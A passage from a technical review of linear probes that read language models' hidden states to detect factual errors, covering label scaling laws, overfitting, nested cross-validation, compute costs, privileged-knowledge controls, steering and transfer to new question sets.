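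The 14B model has 14.77 billion parameters, so its floor is 0.147 × 14.77^(−0.216) ≈ 0.082. With 5,000 labels, D√N is 5,000 × 3.84 ≈ 19,200, and the fraction is 3,427/(3,427 + 19,200) ≈ 0.151. The predicted error is therefore 0.082 + 0.418 × 0.151 ≈ 0.145, an AUROC of about 0.855. This is consistent with the measured curve, which reached an error of 0.15 at about 3,700 labels and 0.10 at about 17,000.

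The formula can also be solved for the number of labels needed to reach a target error. The table shows the results for an error of 0.15.

| Qwen2.5 model | Labels needed, from the formula | Labels needed, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Out of reach | Not reached with a million |
| 1.5B | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| 3B | 20,000 | 8,500 |
| 7B | 7,900 | 16,000 |
| 14B | 4,600 | 3,700 |
| 32B | 2,600 | 6,800 |
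| 72B | 1,500 | 790 |

The formula gets the trend right, but most of its answers are off by a factor of two or three, even though it was fitted to data from these models. It is better at predicting error than at estimating how many labels are needed, because a small mistake in the predicted error can mean a large one in the number of labels.

Wu and Wei also fitted the law to a family's smaller models and used it to predict the error of the next size up. With the largest number of labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. Across all label counts, that share was 47%. Predictions made with a few hundred labels are therefore likely to be less accurate than the 72% figure suggests.

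The constants must also be refitted for each family and task. At eight billion parameters, getting halfway to the floor takes about 1,200 labels for a Qwen2.5 model but 140 for a Qwen3.5 model. For hidden instructions in Qwen2.5, B is 111 instead of 3,427.

Most monitors would read assistant models rather than base models. When Wu and Wei trained single-layer probes on the assistant versions of Qwen2.5, the law fitted to the base models predicted too high an error in all 56 tests, by 0.084 on average. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, it is unclear whether N should be the total or the active parameter count. One Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters and uses three billion per token. Its single-layer probe had an error of 0.044, while the law predicts 0.028 from the total count and 0.089 from the active count.

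### When the all-layer probe pulls ahead

The single-layer probe improves quickly at first and then more slowly. To fit its curve, Wu and Wei add a constant g:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B^g/(B^g + (D√N)^g)

For Qwen2.5, B is only 304 for this probe, so it needs far fewer labels than the all-layer probe to cover half the distance to its floor. But because g is 0.61, covering 90% of the distance takes about 37 times as many labels as covering half, compared with nine times for the all-layer probe, where g is 1. The all-layer probe also has a lower floor, so the two curves eventually cross.

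Using only the models up to 14B, Wu and Wei predicted that the all-layer probe would start to outperform the single-layer probe on the 32B model at 9,300 labels. In their measurements, it did so at about 9,100.

With 32 labels, the single-layer probe outperformed the all-layer probe at every model size, by as much as 0.28 AUROC at 72B. The all-layer probe first did better at 10,000 labels for the three largest models and at about 32,000 for the four smaller ones. With a million labels, it led by 0.08 AUROC at 0.5B but by less than 0.005 at 32B and 72B.

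The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the all-layer probe also uses every token. The extra tokens seem to matter a great deal, judging by Wu and Wei's one-layer probe with learned weights for the last 64 tokens. For the 32B model, this probe overtook the last-token probe at 316 labels, far fewer than the all-layer probe needed. With a million labels, its lead over the last-token probe was 0.008, still larger than the all-layer probe's. For the 7B model, it was already ahead of the last-token probe at 10,000 labels, while the all-layer probe was still behind.

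Wu and Wei scored this probe on a smaller test set, so the margins are not exactly comparable. Still, reading more tokens at one layer may account for the whole advantage on large models. Training the streaming probe on one layer would test this directly.

The single-layer probe's lead with very few labels may also be overstated. Thirty-two labels are too few to reliably rank the 40 combinations of depth and penalty that Wu and Wei tried for each run. If they used other labelled data to choose, the single-layer probe relied on more than 32 labels. For the all-layer probe, they tried only three penalties, one of them zero, and trained for at least 12,000 steps, using each of the 32 examples at least 375 times. Stopping earlier or using a stronger penalty might have reduced the gap.

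### How extra weights lead to overfitting

If both probes read one token per statement and train on 10,000 statements from the 7B model, the single-layer probe's 3,584 weights are too few to fit random labels perfectly, but the all-layer probe's 100,352 are more than enough. A perfect training score for the all-layer probe would therefore not be evidence that it had learned to detect errors. The streaming probe is more complicated because it reads many tokens, but it also has far more ways to match the training labels by chance.

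The number of weights in a probe is a poor guide to how many labels it needs when the probes being compared use different language models. The table gives the number of labels at which each probe's error has fallen halfway from the level of guessing to its minimum.

| Qwen2.5 model | Weights, single-layer | Halfway labels, single-layer | Weights, all-layer | Halfway labels, all-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
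| 0.5B | 896 | 1,788 | 21,504 | 8,177 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 99 | 100,352 | 2,132 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 15 | 655,360 | 243 |

The all-layer probe has 30 times as many weights for the largest model as for the smallest, but it needs only about 1/34 as many labels to get halfway. This is probably because larger models separate true statements from false ones more clearly, which makes the pattern easier to find. Within each row, the probe with more weights always needs more labels.

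Regularisation is the usual remedy for overfitting. In Lee and colleagues' tests on instruction-tuned models, it helped more than averaging across layers. Their results for base models are less clear, because they report two different averages for logistic regression without a penalty, 0.928 and 0.950. Regularisation gained 0.024 if the first is correct, but only 0.002 if the second is.

A joint probe needs its own penalty. If 28 layers contained identical copies of the same hidden state, a joint probe could produce the same scores as a single-layer probe by using that probe's weights, divided by 28, at every layer. The sum of its squared weights would then be 28 × (1/28)², or 1/28, of the single-layer probe's, so the same λ would penalise it much less. Neighbouring layers in real models are similar enough that a penalty tuned on one layer is too weak for a probe that uses many.

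Another remedy is to reduce each hidden state to a few numbers by projecting it onto chosen directions before training the classifier. In Lee and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, the five directions along which the hidden states varied most gave an AUROC of 0.795. Partial least squares, which finds directions that vary together with the labels, gave 0.926, also with five directions. The first method can easily miss the difference between true and false statements because that difference accounts for so little of the total variation.

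A probe on three partial-least-squares directions beat logistic regression on the full hidden state when there were 200 labels or fewer, but did worse when there were 500 or more. Reducing each of 28 layers to three directions in the same way would leave a joint probe with 84 weights instead of 100,352. The directions would have to be fixed before the classifier is trained, because two linear steps trained together are equivalent to one.

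Reading fewer layers also helps limit overfitting. A joint probe on five layers of the 7B model has 17,920 weights. LayerMix, Lee and colleagues' average of five single-layer probes, has the same number but fits them 3,584 at a time. The choice of which five layers to use can still overfit, however.

### Selection optimism and nested cross-validation

Suppose researchers divide their data into three folds and test probes on two layers, each time training on the other two folds.

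| Layer | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.830 |
| 18 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.823 |

If they report the better average, the score is 0.830. But they chose layer 16 partly because it happened to do well on these folds. A fairer method is to choose the layer for each fold using only the scores on the other two. This gives layer 16 for fold 1, where it scores 0.80, and layer 18 for folds 2 and 3, where it scores 0.81 and 0.80. The average is then 0.803, so the selection optimism (the amount by which the first score was inflated) is 0.027.

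Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured this difference on 16 open models and eleven spelling tasks, such as naming a word's last letter. They tried 12 layers per model and used about 800 examples per task. Averaged over the models, reporting the best layer's score overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The overstatement was no larger for deeper models, but they tried the same number of layers in each. These figures are for accuracy on spelling, so the effect on AUROC for factual errors could be larger or smaller, but 0.019 is several times the gain reported for many multi-layer probes.

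Choosing the layer on the other folds still leaks label information slightly, as Acharya and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, the choice for fold 1 depends on the scores for folds 2 and 3. But the probe tested on fold 2 was trained on folds 1 and 3, so the labels in fold 1 still influenced the choice somewhat.

Nested cross-validation closes the leak by putting one round of cross-validation inside another:

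1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. Divide the remaining data into inner folds and use only those to choose the layers, the penalty and any projection.
3. Train the probe with those choices on all the remaining data.
4. Score it on the outer fold, then repeat for every outer fold and average the results.

With 28 layers, eight penalties and five folds at both levels, the inner rounds require training 28 × 8 × 5 × 5 = 5,600 small probes. Lee and colleagues cross-validated every layer on 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds. At that speed the whole procedure would take roughly 20 minutes, so skipping it would save little time.

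Re-running the tests with five outer folds and three inner ones changed the estimates by at most 0.010. The paper calls this negligible, which is fair for an AUROC of about 0.95, but 0.010 is five times LayerMix's average lead of 0.002 over the best single layer. If five layers were chosen because that number scored highest, some of that lead comes from picking the best score.

### Computation and storage

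A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Qwen2.5 7B has 7.62 billion parameters, so it performs about 15 billion operations per token. The same rule gives the number of operations a probe performs, excluding small extra steps such as rescaling the hidden states.

| Probe | Operations | When | Share of the model's work on one token |
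|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer linear | 7,168 | Once per answer | 0.00005% |
| LayerMix, five layers | 35,840 | Once per answer | 0.0002% |
| All-layer linear | 200,704 | At every token | 0.001% |
| DRIFT | 6 million to 74 million | For each hidden state it reads | 0.04% to 0.5% |

The all-layer probe takes 0.2 million operations per token, which is 28 times as many as the single-layer probe but still only about 1/76,000 of the model's. It also needs little memory, because it can add each layer's contribution to a running total as soon as the layer finishes.

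The last row is for DRIFT, the single-layer detector by Bhatnagar and colleagues, whose versions have about 3 million to 37 million weights. They report that it adds less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate one token. By the count above, that holds only if the detector has fewer than about 7.6 million weights and reads a single hidden state. The larger versions need more computation, particularly the transformers, which process every token of the question, but the amount is still small. The detector can also run while the model is writing. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that an answer that passes the check arrives with no delay, and that switching to a stronger model adds less than the time it takes to generate one token.

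Training is also fast once the hidden states are saved. LayerMix took about 35 seconds on one GPU for 5,000 examples. Roughly 30 of those seconds went to ranking the layers, which is also necessary for finding the best single layer, so the ensemble itself added only a few seconds.

Storing the hidden states can be a bigger problem. Each layer's hidden state is 3,584 two-byte numbers, so saving the last token's states from all 28 layers for 5,000 examples takes about 1 GB.

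| What to save from the 7B model | 5,000 examples | One million examples |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, last token | 36 MB | 7 GB |
| All 28 layers, last token | 1 GB | 200 GB |
| One layer, 96 tokens | 3.4 GB | 690 GB |
| All 28 layers, 96 tokens | 96 GB | 19 TB |

Saving more tokens increases storage faster than saving more layers does. Someone training a streaming probe on a million examples could avoid storing 19 TB by rerunning the language model during training, but then each pass over the data would take as much compute as the first.

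### Labels, access and retraining

Labeling is usually the most demanding part of deploying a probe. The model's own answers have to be marked right or wrong, unlike paired statements built from a database. On large models, the all-layer probe first leads at 10,000 labels, which would take a person about 333 hours at two minutes per answer. A language model can mark answers faster, but the best judges in Valjakka and colleagues' comparison still mismarked at least 12%.

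Wu and Wei suggest using their law to decide whether to reach a target error with more labels or a larger language model. They choose the option with the smaller product of parameters and labels. In one example, they have up to 10,000 labels for each Qwen2.5 model up to 7B and want an all-layer probe with an error of 0.13. The law predicts that the 7B model would need 14,900 labels and the 14B model 7,230, which makes the product slightly smaller for the 14B model. Their measurements confirmed this. In 45 cases where one option's product was at least twice the other's, the law correctly predicted which was smaller in 33. The best of the other rules they tried was right in 26.

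That measure covers only the computation needed to run the training examples through the model. If labelling is the main expense, halving the number of labels makes the 14B model much more attractive. But a larger model also costs more to run for every user, and a team monitoring a model already in use can't simply swap it for another.

Access to hidden states is a stricter limit. A developer can read them in its own model, and anyone can read them in a model with published weights. A customer who receives only text from a closed model can't use any of these probes on it. The software that runs the model also has to pass the chosen hidden states to the probe, which is simpler for one layer than for 28.

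Each new model also needs its own probe. The numbers in a hidden state don't mean the same thing in different models, so a probe's weights normally can't be moved to another model, even one with hidden states of the same length. The team can reuse labels for paired statements, because a statement's truth doesn't depend on the model, but it has to generate and mark new answers, because the new model will answer some questions differently. At the 4.3 seconds per answer that Salehmohamed and colleagues measured for Llama 2 7B, generating 10,000 answers one at a time would take about 12 hours, compared with about half a minute to train LayerMix.

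## Testing whether the probe reads the model's own knowledge

Training a new probe for every model makes most sense if each probe reads something specific to its model. A high AUROC doesn't show that it does, because some questions are hard for every model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), accuracy was 62%, 33% and 20% in three categories of question. If the categories were equally large, a score based only on a question's category would have an AUROC of 0.70.

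Detecting that a question is hard can still be useful for monitoring, but a classifier that needs less compute might detect this just as well. Researchers check for this by comparing the probe with classifiers that are given less information.

| Comparison | What it means if the comparison scores as well as the probe |
|---|---|
| Same probe, labels shuffled at random | Information has leaked from the test data into training |
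| Same probe, one random label for each name or question | The probe can memorise names or questions |
| Classifier on words and length | The text alone predicts the errors |
| The model's output probabilities | Reading the hidden state adds nothing |
| Same kind of probe on another model | The probe may only be reading how hard the question is |

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.5 on new answers. Lee and colleagues ran this check and got 0.500 ± 0.003. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to difficulty as well as to the model's knowledge, so passing the check doesn't show which of the two a probe reads.

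In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task that assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

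A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo had encoded parts of speech. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy.

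Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is present. Comparisons between layers for error detection could have the same problem.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that there is no reason to penalise a probe for being able to memorise, and that a more complex probe gives a better idea of what a hidden state contains. This dispute matters less for error detection if researchers split the data by question and subject, because memorised labels then don't help on the test set. Question difficulty is a bigger problem because what a probe learns about it carries over to new questions.

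*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more recent control for a similar problem. Its probes read hidden states from different positions in a chain of reasoning and predict which states lead to a correct answer. Some positions succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well just by identifying the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, separately for each task and layer. These control probes could learn only each position's success rate. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B.

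The same method would work for error probes. Researchers could shuffle the labels only among questions that other models get wrong equally often. A probe's advantage over this control would show how much it detects beyond question difficulty.

### Words, length and difficulty

Length is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. When Lee and colleagues removed its effect from their data, AUROC changed by at most 0.003. But they used paired statements, and a model's own mistakes can be much easier to recognise from the text.

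Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models to write the conclusion of a logical argument. For a model with four billion parameters, a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, detected failures with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so the classifier could detect failures without access to the model.

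In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a classifier using the hidden state was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prompt-based classifier, whose inputs included the question's category. Within one category it was 3.0 points more accurate, and within another it was 2.5 points less accurate. All three differences were smaller than the variation between test folds.

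Comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same question controls for difficulty more directly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested a probe on 73 such pairs, using the hidden states at the start of each attempt, before the answer. The probe ranked the right attempt higher in 74% of pairs (95% interval, 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for output probabilities and features of the question. Across different questions, adding the hidden states to those simpler measures raised AUROC by only about 0.05. The probe therefore read something besides difficulty, but difficulty accounted for much of its success on ordinary test sets.

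### When the output probabilities are enough

The model already computes its output probabilities, so a probe is worth adding only if it outperforms them. In their main experiment, Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe tested on unfamiliar argument structures separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

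This knowledge can also be detected without a probe. The margin between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887. Suppose the margins are 6 and 5 for two valid conclusions, and 4 and 3 for two invalid ones. The model says "yes" to all four because every margin is above zero, but the margins still rank both valid conclusions above both invalid ones. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 4.5 would make all four answers correct.

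Moving the real model's cut-off raised its accuracy from 50% to 81% on argument structures that Villuri and colleagues had not used to set the cut-off. Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81%, mainly by shifting the margins so that about half fell below zero. The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen3.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
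| Accuracy with an adjusted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model wrote neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of its 1,200 replies, which is partly why its written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's. The probe's lead over the margin fell from about 0.08 at 0.6B to 0.01 at 8B.

Comparing the margin's AUROC with the probe's helps identify what went wrong. If both are high but the answers are poor, the cut-off is wrong, and anyone who can see the output probabilities can correct it. If only the probe's is high, the hidden state contains information that the output loses. If both are low, the model probably hasn't worked out the answer. Villuri and colleagues found an example of this when they asked Qwen3-0.6B to track an ant across a grid. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's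 AUROC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58. For two or three moves, they were 0.59 and 0.70.

Part of the probe's score of 0.964 comes from how plausible each conclusion sounds, since a probe still scored 0.817 after the researchers removed the premises. The best evidence that the probe detected more than plausibility comes from invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones, but with their roles swapped. It scored 0.592 on these without the premises and 0.915 with them.

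This experiment doesn't test for privileged knowledge, because whether a conclusion is valid doesn't depend on the model. A probe on a different model, Phi-3.5, scored 0.990 on the same conclusions.

On factual questions, how much a probe improves on output probabilities depends on the test items. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes did far better than output-based measures on common misconceptions but only tied with them on standard questions. In Lee and colleagues' tests on paired statements, the best single-layer probe scored 0.952, compared with 0.660 for asking the model whether the answer was true and 0.533 for a measure of how unlikely the text was under the model. A model may assign high probability to a popular misconception, so that probability does little to reveal the error.

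*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with output probabilities on seven models' own answers to 500 trivia questions. In the five largest models, the average probability of the answer's tokens had a higher AUROC than the probe (0.752 against 0.671 for Qwen2.5 7B). The probe was scored at the best of five token positions, which favored it, but it read no further than the first few tokens of the answer, while the average covered all of them. The probe was also trained on only about 400 questions. Still, these are the kind of answers a monitor would check, so a multi-layer probe should be compared with output probabilities as well as with a single-layer probe.

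### Masked by Consensus

*Masked by Consensus* tests for privileged knowledge by comparing probes on different models. The researchers collected answers from Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. To predict Llama's errors, for example, they trained a linear probe on Llama's hidden state at the last token of the question. They also trained probes to predict Llama's errors from the other models' hidden states for the same question. They did the same with an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but doesn't answer questions. The own-model advantage is the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe.

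On the full test sets, only Gemma had a consistent advantage, and only on factual questions. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors, so they may simply be more informative about questions in general.

However, the full test sets could hide privileged knowledge, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe that read Gemma's hidden states and predicted Gemma's errors perfectly would also be right about Llama on about 80% of those questions, without any information about Llama. The researchers therefore kept the trained probes but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

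The table shows the own-model advantage at the best layer in an extended test that added Qwen3 32B. Each cell gives the result for all questions, then for questions where the models disagreed.

| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Mintaka | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.031, 0.081 | 0.024, 0.035 | 0.011, 0.056 | −0.004, 0.005 | −0.028, −0.145 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007, 0.030 | −0.012, 0.042 | −0.011, 0.065 | −0.010, −0.007 | −0.009, −0.090 |
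| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005, 0.039 | 0.000, 0.031 | 0.009, 0.033 | 0.004, 0.011 | −0.029, −0.096 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.001, 0.012 | −0.003, 0.045 | −0.005, 0.005 | −0.016, 0.001 | −0.018, 0.015 |

On the three factual sets, a model's own probe did better than another model's probe in all 12 cases where the models disagreed, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. On MATH, the two did almost equally well. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, another model's probe did better for all three smaller models. The GSM1K figures are less certain because each pair of smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems, compared with at least 1,588 questions for TriviaQA.

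The paper summarises the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the model's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect AUROC, averaged over layers. For the three smaller models, the average advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC.

Some of this advantage may come from information that misleads the outside probes. The imaginary probe that predicts Gemma's errors perfectly would be wrong about Llama on every question that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Llama's own probe could then do better without using any information specific to Llama. The privileged knowledge in this case would be in Gemma's hidden states. The result is therefore good evidence that hidden states contain model-specific information about factual errors, but the size of the advantage doesn't show how much a model's own hidden states add.

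The researchers suggest that the results differ for mathematics because factual recall depends on what each model has stored, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem. But all the probes read the end of the question, before the models wrote up to 32 tokens for a factual answer or up to 2,048 tokens of working for a mathematics problem. Many mathematical mistakes probably arise in that working, so a probe that reads it might find privileged knowledge that these probes missed.

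On factual questions, the own-model advantage appeared only after the early layers, so adding early layers to a probe may mostly add information about the question. However, the researchers measured only six or seven layers per model and never combined them.

They also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and ran the list through the model. Probes on the resulting hidden states kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets and 76% on MATH, but did no better than guessing on GSM1K. Familiar names therefore account for much of the signal on factual questions. But the hidden states still came from the model being tested, so this familiarity could itself be privileged knowledge.

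### Whether self-reports show privileged access

If hidden states contain privileged knowledge, a model might be able to report it when asked. Song and colleagues found no sign of this in their tests of grammar and word prediction. Their 21 models included nearly identical versions of OLMo 2 trained from different random starting points. A model with privileged access should predict its own probabilities better than it predicts those of a nearly identical model.

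In the grammar test, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. In word prediction, models had no advantage in predicting themselves, even on nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, which have no correct answer for models to agree on.

This doesn't contradict *Masked by Consensus*, because a hidden state can contain information that a model's replies leave out, and knowledge of grammar may work differently from knowledge of facts. But comparing near-identical copies of a model is a stricter test than comparing Gemma with Llama. If a probe on one copy of OLMo predicted another copy's factual errors as accurately as that other copy's own probe did, the privileged knowledge would come from shared training rather than from anything unique to one copy.

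### The error-correction study

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again, judged whether that answer was correct, and gave a second answer. A linear probe read the hidden state at the line break after the first answer, before the model was asked to judge it.

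The researchers compared this probe with the model's visible signals, such as its stated confidence and the probabilities of its tokens. They also trained a classifier on 202 surface features, made up of word counts and the lengths of the question and answer. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Outcome to predict | Surface features | Visible signals combined | Probe at layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges its answer correct | 0.564 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
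| The model changes its answer | 0.564 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| The second answer is correct | 0.585 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The last two rows give results for the probe and visible signals on questions where the first answer was wrong. The final row covers only the 856 of these questions where the model changed its answer.

Surface features can't explain the probe's success in the first two rows, but those rows concern what the model does next, not whether its answer is true. The model accepted 68% of its wrong answers when it checked them, so a probe that predicts the model's judgment perfectly would still miss many errors.

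In the last row, which is the most relevant to what the model knows, the probe scored only 0.029 higher than the surface features. With 856 answers, a difference that small could be due to chance. The evidence from Qwen2.5 7B is stronger, since the probe scored 0.774 and the visible signals scored 0.568.

The researchers also controlled for how hard each question was for Gemma, measured by the share of its 20 sampled answers that were correct. The probe still improved predictions of whether the model would change its answer and whether its second answer would be correct. This is a stronger control than surface features, because similarly worded questions can differ greatly in difficulty.

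### What steering adds

A probe can show that a direction in the hidden state is associated with errors, but not that the model uses that direction. Steering tests this by changing the hidden state while the model is running:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original hidden state, d is the probe's direction, and α sets how far to move h along d. If moving h along d away from errors improves the model's answers, and moving it the same distance in random directions doesn't, then d probably plays some part in producing those answers.

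In Lee and colleagues' small steering test, steering along the mean-difference direction affected multiple-choice accuracy, while random directions had no consistent effect. Steering along the weights of the logistic regression, which detects errors better, had no clear effect on accuracy, which stayed between 0.325 and 0.330.

Cho and colleagues report that steering changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. They also erased the directions that separated correct from incorrect answers, which reduced detection to chance. The erasure test shows which information the probe needs, but not whether the model uses it.

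Roy and colleagues got the opposite result. They steered seven models at six strengths, and no wrong answer became correct. They suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that changing one layer at one token may be too crude. The same result could also occur if steering barely changed the answers or made them incoherent.

*HACK* (2025) suggests another reason. It separated wrong answers where the model had the relevant knowledge from those where it didn't, and steering helped much more when the model had the knowledge. Moving a hidden state away from "error" can't supply a fact the model never learned. This might also explain why steering helped in Lee and colleagues' multiple-choice test, where the correct answer was among the options, but not when Roy and colleagues' models had to produce the answer.

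A direction can also affect confidence without affecting accuracy. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested this in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. Steering along a direction that detected correctness changed the probability of the model's chosen answer slightly, but didn't make the right answer more likely or improve accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along a direction for stated confidence raised or lowered that confidence roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Changing stated confidence could be enough to prevent self-knowledge errors, because a model that doesn't know an answer can avoid the error by sounding less sure.

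The error-correction study used a related method called activation patching. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, so Gemma could no longer detect errors in its answer. They then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 30 recovered about 74% of the model's ability to detect errors, while restoring the answer's last token at layer 15 recovered nearly all of that ability.

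Probes could also predict the model's judgment at two later tokens, but restoring those hidden states had no effect at any layer. A probe can therefore read a signal where the model doesn't use it. The reverse test gave a different result for the line break. Replacing its hidden state with an average did no harm on its own, apparently because the answer's last token carried much the same information.

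Steering and patching can't replace the other controls. If a model uses a signal for how hard a question looks, changing that signal would change its answers, even though another model could compute the same signal.

### The experiment that multi-layer probes still need

No published multi-layer study appears to have run all these controls at every depth. Lee and colleagues came closest, with shuffled labels, length, output probabilities and a steering test at one layer of one model, but they didn't train probes on another model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* did this at several depths, but only with single-layer probes, and it left steering to future work.

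The missing comparison matters because a joint probe has more ways to pick up wording and difficulty, particularly from early layers. Its advantage over a single-layer probe could come entirely from reading the question better. An experiment to test this would have five parts:

1. Have several models answer the same factual questions, including two copies of one model trained from different random starting points.
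2. For each model, train a single-layer probe, a layer ensemble and a joint probe on its own hidden states, and the same three on every other model's hidden states. Use the first model's labels throughout, and choose layers and penalties by nested cross-validation.
3. At every layer, and for each combination of layers, compare the probes with classifiers on the text, with output probabilities, and with labels shuffled among equally hard questions.
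4. Score everything on all questions and again where the models disagree, with factual and relational errors kept apart.
5. Steer each layer separately and then several together, using random directions of the same length as a control.

Suppose, on questions where the models disagree, probing several layers instead of one raises the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.65 with the model's own hidden states but leaves it at 0.58 with another model's. The extra layers would seem to add privileged knowledge. If both AUROCs rose by 0.03, the extra layers would more likely be adding information about the question.

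The experiment would need many questions. With 2,000 disagreements, split evenly between right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.012. Halving the standard error would require 8,000 disagreements, or about 40,000 questions if the models disagree on a fifth of them. Comparing probes on the same questions reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them, but an advantage as small as LayerMix's 0.002 would still be very hard to attribute to privileged knowledge.

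## Performance on new questions and choice of an alarm threshold

A probe used as a monitor scores answers that nobody has graded, often on subjects missing from its training data. It may rank these answers badly. Even if it ranks them well, it may raise far too many or too few alarms because all the scores have shifted relative to a fixed threshold.

### Transfer between question sets

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP, their joint probe with attention across layers, on questions from outside its training set. They used TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three relations from the database Wikidata, which link a city to its country, a player to a date of birth and a film to its cast. They trained on each of these five sets and tested on each of the others, which gave twenty train-test pairs. They also trained a logistic regression at every layer and tried four ways of getting a single prediction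 from those probes. The table gives CLAP's average percentage gain in AUROC over each of the four methods.

| Model | Last layer | Best layer on validation data | Most confident layer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 4.9 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.1 | 1.3 | −1.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | −1.6 | −2.2 | 5.9 |

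The fairest comparison is with the layer that did best on validation data from the training set. CLAP outperformed that layer by 1.4% on average, but did worse on Llama 3.1. If these gains are relative, a 1.4% gain on an AUROC of 0.60 is less than 0.01.

The percentages also don't show how well any of the detectors worked. In a separate test on Llama 7B, CLAP had an AUROC of 0.574 on the city questions after training on TriviaQA and 0.558 after training on Natural Questions. A probe of similar size that joined the layers without attention scored 0.568 and 0.544. Suresh and colleagues call CLAP's advantage significant, but it is smaller than the variation between CLAP's own training runs (0.010 and 0.026), and all four scores are close to guessing. On Gemma 2B, the same transfer from TriviaQA to cities gave 0.790, higher than CLAP's score on TriviaQA itself. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

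DRIFT, the single-layer detector by Bhatnagar and colleagues, transferred more reliably. They trained it on each of their four question sets and tested it on the other three. They always read layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B, because choosing a layer on the target set would have defeated the test's purpose. The choice wasn't entirely blind, since performance on WebQuestions, one of the four sets, peaked around layer 20. Most transfers had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 from the question alone and 0.75 to 0.93 with the answer included.

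The question sets probably explain much of the difference from CLAP. Three of DRIFT's four sets contain short, open questions on mixed topics, so a probe trained on one is tested on similar material in the others. A Wikidata relation repeats one question with different names, so the probe can't use the topic or the wording and has to detect how well the model knows each name. Bhatnagar and colleagues also labelled about 31,000 of Qwen's TriviaQA answers, while Suresh and colleagues trained on 5,000 per set.

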